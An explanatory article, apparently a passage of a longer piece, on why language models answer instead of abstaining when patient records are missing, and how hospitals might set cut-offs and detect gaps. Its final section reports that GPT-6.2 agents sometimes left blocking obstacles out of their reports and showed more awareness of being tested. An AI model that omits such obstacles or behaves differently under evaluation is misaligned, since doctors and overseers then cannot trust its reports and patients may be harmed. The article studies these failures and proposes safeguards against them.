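*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, though not a medical one. It tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or too little detail. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, made abstention 24% worse on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models. Questions with too little detail are the most similar to a file with a missing record, but the 24% average doesn't show how the models did on those alone.

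A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't detect the gap, or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found evidence of the second problem in reasoning models, which could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often didn't abstain on the unsolvable ones. If that carries over to patient files, models already detect some missing records. Better training could get them to abstain, or a separate detector could flag the gaps. Neither would help when nothing in the file indicates that a record is missing.

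Most of these figures describe models that a hospital would no longer choose. AbstentionBench appeared in June 2025, before the GPT-6 models, and the other tests used even older systems. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its earlier models at handling unclear instructions. The model fills routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. That is close to the right rule for fetching a record. But the model has to recognise which gaps are consequential, and a missing letter that nobody mentions leaves no visible gap. A hospital would have to test the current model on its own folders.

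### Why training can teach guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models answer when they should abstain. A language model first learns from a very large body of text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. The paper argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Whether a particular patient bled at the second hospital is the same kind of fact, and if the letter recording it is missing, the model has never seen that fact.

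Further training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so always guessing gives the best score. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model does better to abstain.

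The table gives the average score for a guess under different penalties. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 9 gives a cut-off of 90%, the same as Chow's rule when abstaining counts as a tenth of an error. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. They also recommend changing how the popular benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests of honesty wouldn't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

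Abstention drops after reasoning training, which fits this argument because that training usually rewards a correct final answer. But reasoning training also changes many other things about a model, so the drop doesn't prove the argument.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that any single score puts a value on abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, and the hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly) counts it as a right one. Suppose one model answers 500 of 10,000 questions and gets 5 wrong, while another answers 8,000 and gets 800 wrong. The first has the lower hallucination rate and the second the higher accuracy. Neither score shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also get only 5 wrong if it answered just the 500 questions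 it was most confident about.

### The penalty a hospital should set

For the blood thinner, the hospital can work out the penalty for a wrong statement from the harms in the worked example. If the model gives no answer about a patient's history, the doctor withholds the drug, and the harm is 15 units. If the model correctly writes "no serious bleed", the doctor prescribes the drug and the harm falls to 5, a gain of 10. If the model writes this wrongly, the harm rises to 30, a loss of 15. A wrong statement therefore does 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, so the model should make the statement only if it is at least 60% likely to be true.

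The cut-off is higher if a nurse can phone the second hospital when the model abstains. Suppose a call adds a loss of 2 units and always gets the record. A correct "no serious bleed" then saves only those 2 units. A wrong one adds 13, because the total loss is 30 with prescribing and would have been 17 with a call. The penalty for a wrong answer is 6.5 times the reward for a correct one, and the cut-off rises to 87%. Developers who train a model to abstain therefore need to know what happens after it does.

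Neither cut-off helps if the model can't detect that a letter is missing. As with silent gaps in a table, the model then can't distinguish between the 9,000 patients with no bleed on file. "No serious bleed" is true for 89% of them, so the claim passes both cut-offs for all 9,000.

### Training a model to abstain or adding a selector

Developers can train a language model to abstain, or they can leave it unchanged, estimate its confidence in each answer and withhold answers below a cut-off. Abstention training had seemed to work better, and Zhang and colleagues investigated why, using three open models and three sets of factual questions.

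They compared the two methods at the same answer rate, and separated the gains from answering better (answering ability) from the gains from choosing better which answers to withhold (distinguishing ability). If c is the answer rate and r₀ is the share of wrong answers before any abstention, then:

selective risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrected, divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were wrong.

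Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong, and each method then withholds 300 answers. The table uses values of G_ans and G_dis close to the averages Zhang and colleagues found.

| Method | Wrong answers withheld | Wrong answers corrected (net) | Wrong answers left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the probability of the answer's words | 180 | 0 | 220 | 31.4% |
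| Cut-off on semantic entropy | 252 | 0 | 148 | 21.1% |
| Abstention training | 252 | 35 | 113 | 16.1% |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is given the same question several times, is a stronger measure of confidence. When it was used to decide which answers to withhold, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong on average. The figure was 84.3% for TruthRL, which trains models to abstain by scoring a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

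Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a selector afterwards. The selector was a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is right. At the same answer rates, selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other abstention-training methods. The new method did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but a probe refitted to the new model worked nearly as well as before. A hospital that updates its language model should therefore refit the selector too.

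A hospital has another reason to keep the selector separate. TruthRL's standard reward corresponds to a cut-off of 50%, but the blood thinner decision requires 60% or 87%. Retraining with a different reward may not raise the cut-off enough, since TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

These experiments used questions about public facts, so models answered better by recalling more of them. Training cannot make a model recall a letter it has never read. When records are missing, the hospital can therefore gain only from better choices about when to abstain, and abstention training had no clear advantage over a good selector in making those choices.

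### When repeated answers agree

Sampling works well for catching details the model invents. Suppose a doctor asks for the date of the patient's last haemoglobin test, which isn't in the folder. Asked ten times, the model might give five different dates, twice each. The semantic entropy is −Σ p × ln p, where p is the share of samples with each meaning, so here it is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.61. The software would withhold the answer.

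If the doctor asks whether the patient has ever had a serious bleed, the model may answer "no" in all ten samples, because nothing in the folder suggests a bleed. This gives an entropy of 0, the most confident score possible, yet the answer is wrong for half of the patients without a letter. Sampling measures whether the model's answers agree, and they can agree because they all rest on the same incomplete folder. A probe may do better if the network's activations reflect that something is missing, but a developer has no reason to expect this from a probe trained on trivia questions. The probe would need training examples of folders with letters removed.

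Developers could also learn the cut-off from users' reactions. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, propose a method called ExAUL that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer:

1. The model drafts an answer, and the software gives it a confidence score.
2. The software picks a cut-off at random from a fixed list, favouring those that have done well so far.
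3. If the score reaches the cut-off, the user sees the answer and rates it. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know".
4. The software updates its record of each cut-off, and the next question begins.

The software can learn about many cut-offs from one rating. If an answer scoring 0.8 gets a thumbs-down, that counts against every cut-off up to 0.8, because each would have let the answer through. Lee, Jung and Park prove that the share of wrong answers can exceed the target only by a margin that roughly halves each time the number of cases quadruples. The proof holds even if the cases change over time, which would suit a hospital whose records go missing for changing reasons. The method kept errors near the target in tests with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1 on general questions and simulated conversations.

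Thumbs-up ratings are unreliable when records are missing, because a doctor who reads "no serious bleed" usually has the same incomplete folder as the model. Suppose the model writes this for the 2,000 patients without a letter and is wrong about 1,000 of them, but doctors discover only 100 of the mistakes. The software then calculates an error rate of 5%, and with a 10% target it keeps answering although half of the statements are false. The ratings have to come from cases where somebody has obtained the record, such as the random sample of patients about whom staff phone the second hospital.

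### Listing what the answer depends on

Another remedy is to make the model write down what it needs before it answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this for scientific claims. A language model breaks a claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true and marks the critical ones. A second model then compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence, and the software labels the condition as supported, contradicted or missing. It uses "missing" when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the condition, so silence doesn't count as weak agreement.

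Suppose a patient can safely start a blood thinner only if they have good kidney function, take no interacting drugs and have had no serious bleed at any hospital. The patient's folder supports the first two conditions but contains nothing about the third.

Abdaljalil and colleagues use two rules for combining the labels. The rule for checking claims requires support for every critical condition, so a gap in the evidence leads to "not enough information". The rule for answering questions from medical abstracts gives "yes" if the evidence supports one condition and contradicts none of the others. The second rule makes sense for a research abstract, which rarely covers everything, but it would be dangerous to apply it to a patient's folder.

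A related problem is that their confidence score uses only the condition with the strongest evidence. Clear proof of good kidney function would therefore give the whole claim a high score even if nobody had checked for bleeds. A hospital should instead score the claim by the critical condition with the weakest evidence. Across six language models and two sets of scientific questions, Abdaljalil and colleagues found that withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially, while the choice of language model made only a modest difference. Those tests used published text as evidence and did not include records lost between hospitals.

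A hospital can require the model to list missing documents before it gives advice. If the model writes the list itself, though, it will tend to leave out a letter that nothing in the file mentions. It is safer for the hospital to supply a list of expected documents, such as a reply from every hospital the patient has visited and a drug list from every pharmacy, and have ordinary software flag any that are missing, as it would flag missing values in a table. The model can then add missing items that aren't on the hospital's list, such as a scan result that a doctor mentions in passing.

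Developers can stress-test the prompt on linked folders, much as they would a tabular model, by removing some letters but leaving the documents that mention them, and removing others along with every mention. They should also count false alarms. Suppose the model identifies the missing letter in 90% of folders with a letter removed, but also flags a nonexistent document as missing in 30% of complete folders. Among the 10,000 patients in the worked example, staff would get 1,800 useful alerts and 2,400 false ones.

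### When the model leaves out a gap it found

Language models increasingly work as agents that open files, query databases and run programs on their own before reporting back. When an agent tries to open the second hospital's missing letter, an error message alerts it to the gap, but the agent still needs to tell the hospital.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". The tests used general work, not patient records, but the failure would matter more in a hospital, because a doctor can read an agent's summary that doesn't mention a missing letter even though the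 software has recorded that it is missing.

Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to, and a hospital can quickly add its own instructions. But the improvement in tests may not carry over fully to real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. He expects this to make evaluations more misleading over time, so he treats an unchanged score as a regression.

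If an agent fails to mention even one in twenty of the 2,000 missing letters, 100 reports will look complete. If doctors prescribe the blood thinner to all 100 patients, the 50 with a history of bleeding will have about 15 serious bleeds. The hospital's software already logs the result of every request, so it can print "no reply from the second hospital" at the top of the report, whatever the agent has written underneath. It can also hold back any report that describes the patient's bleeding history when the log shows that no letter arrived.
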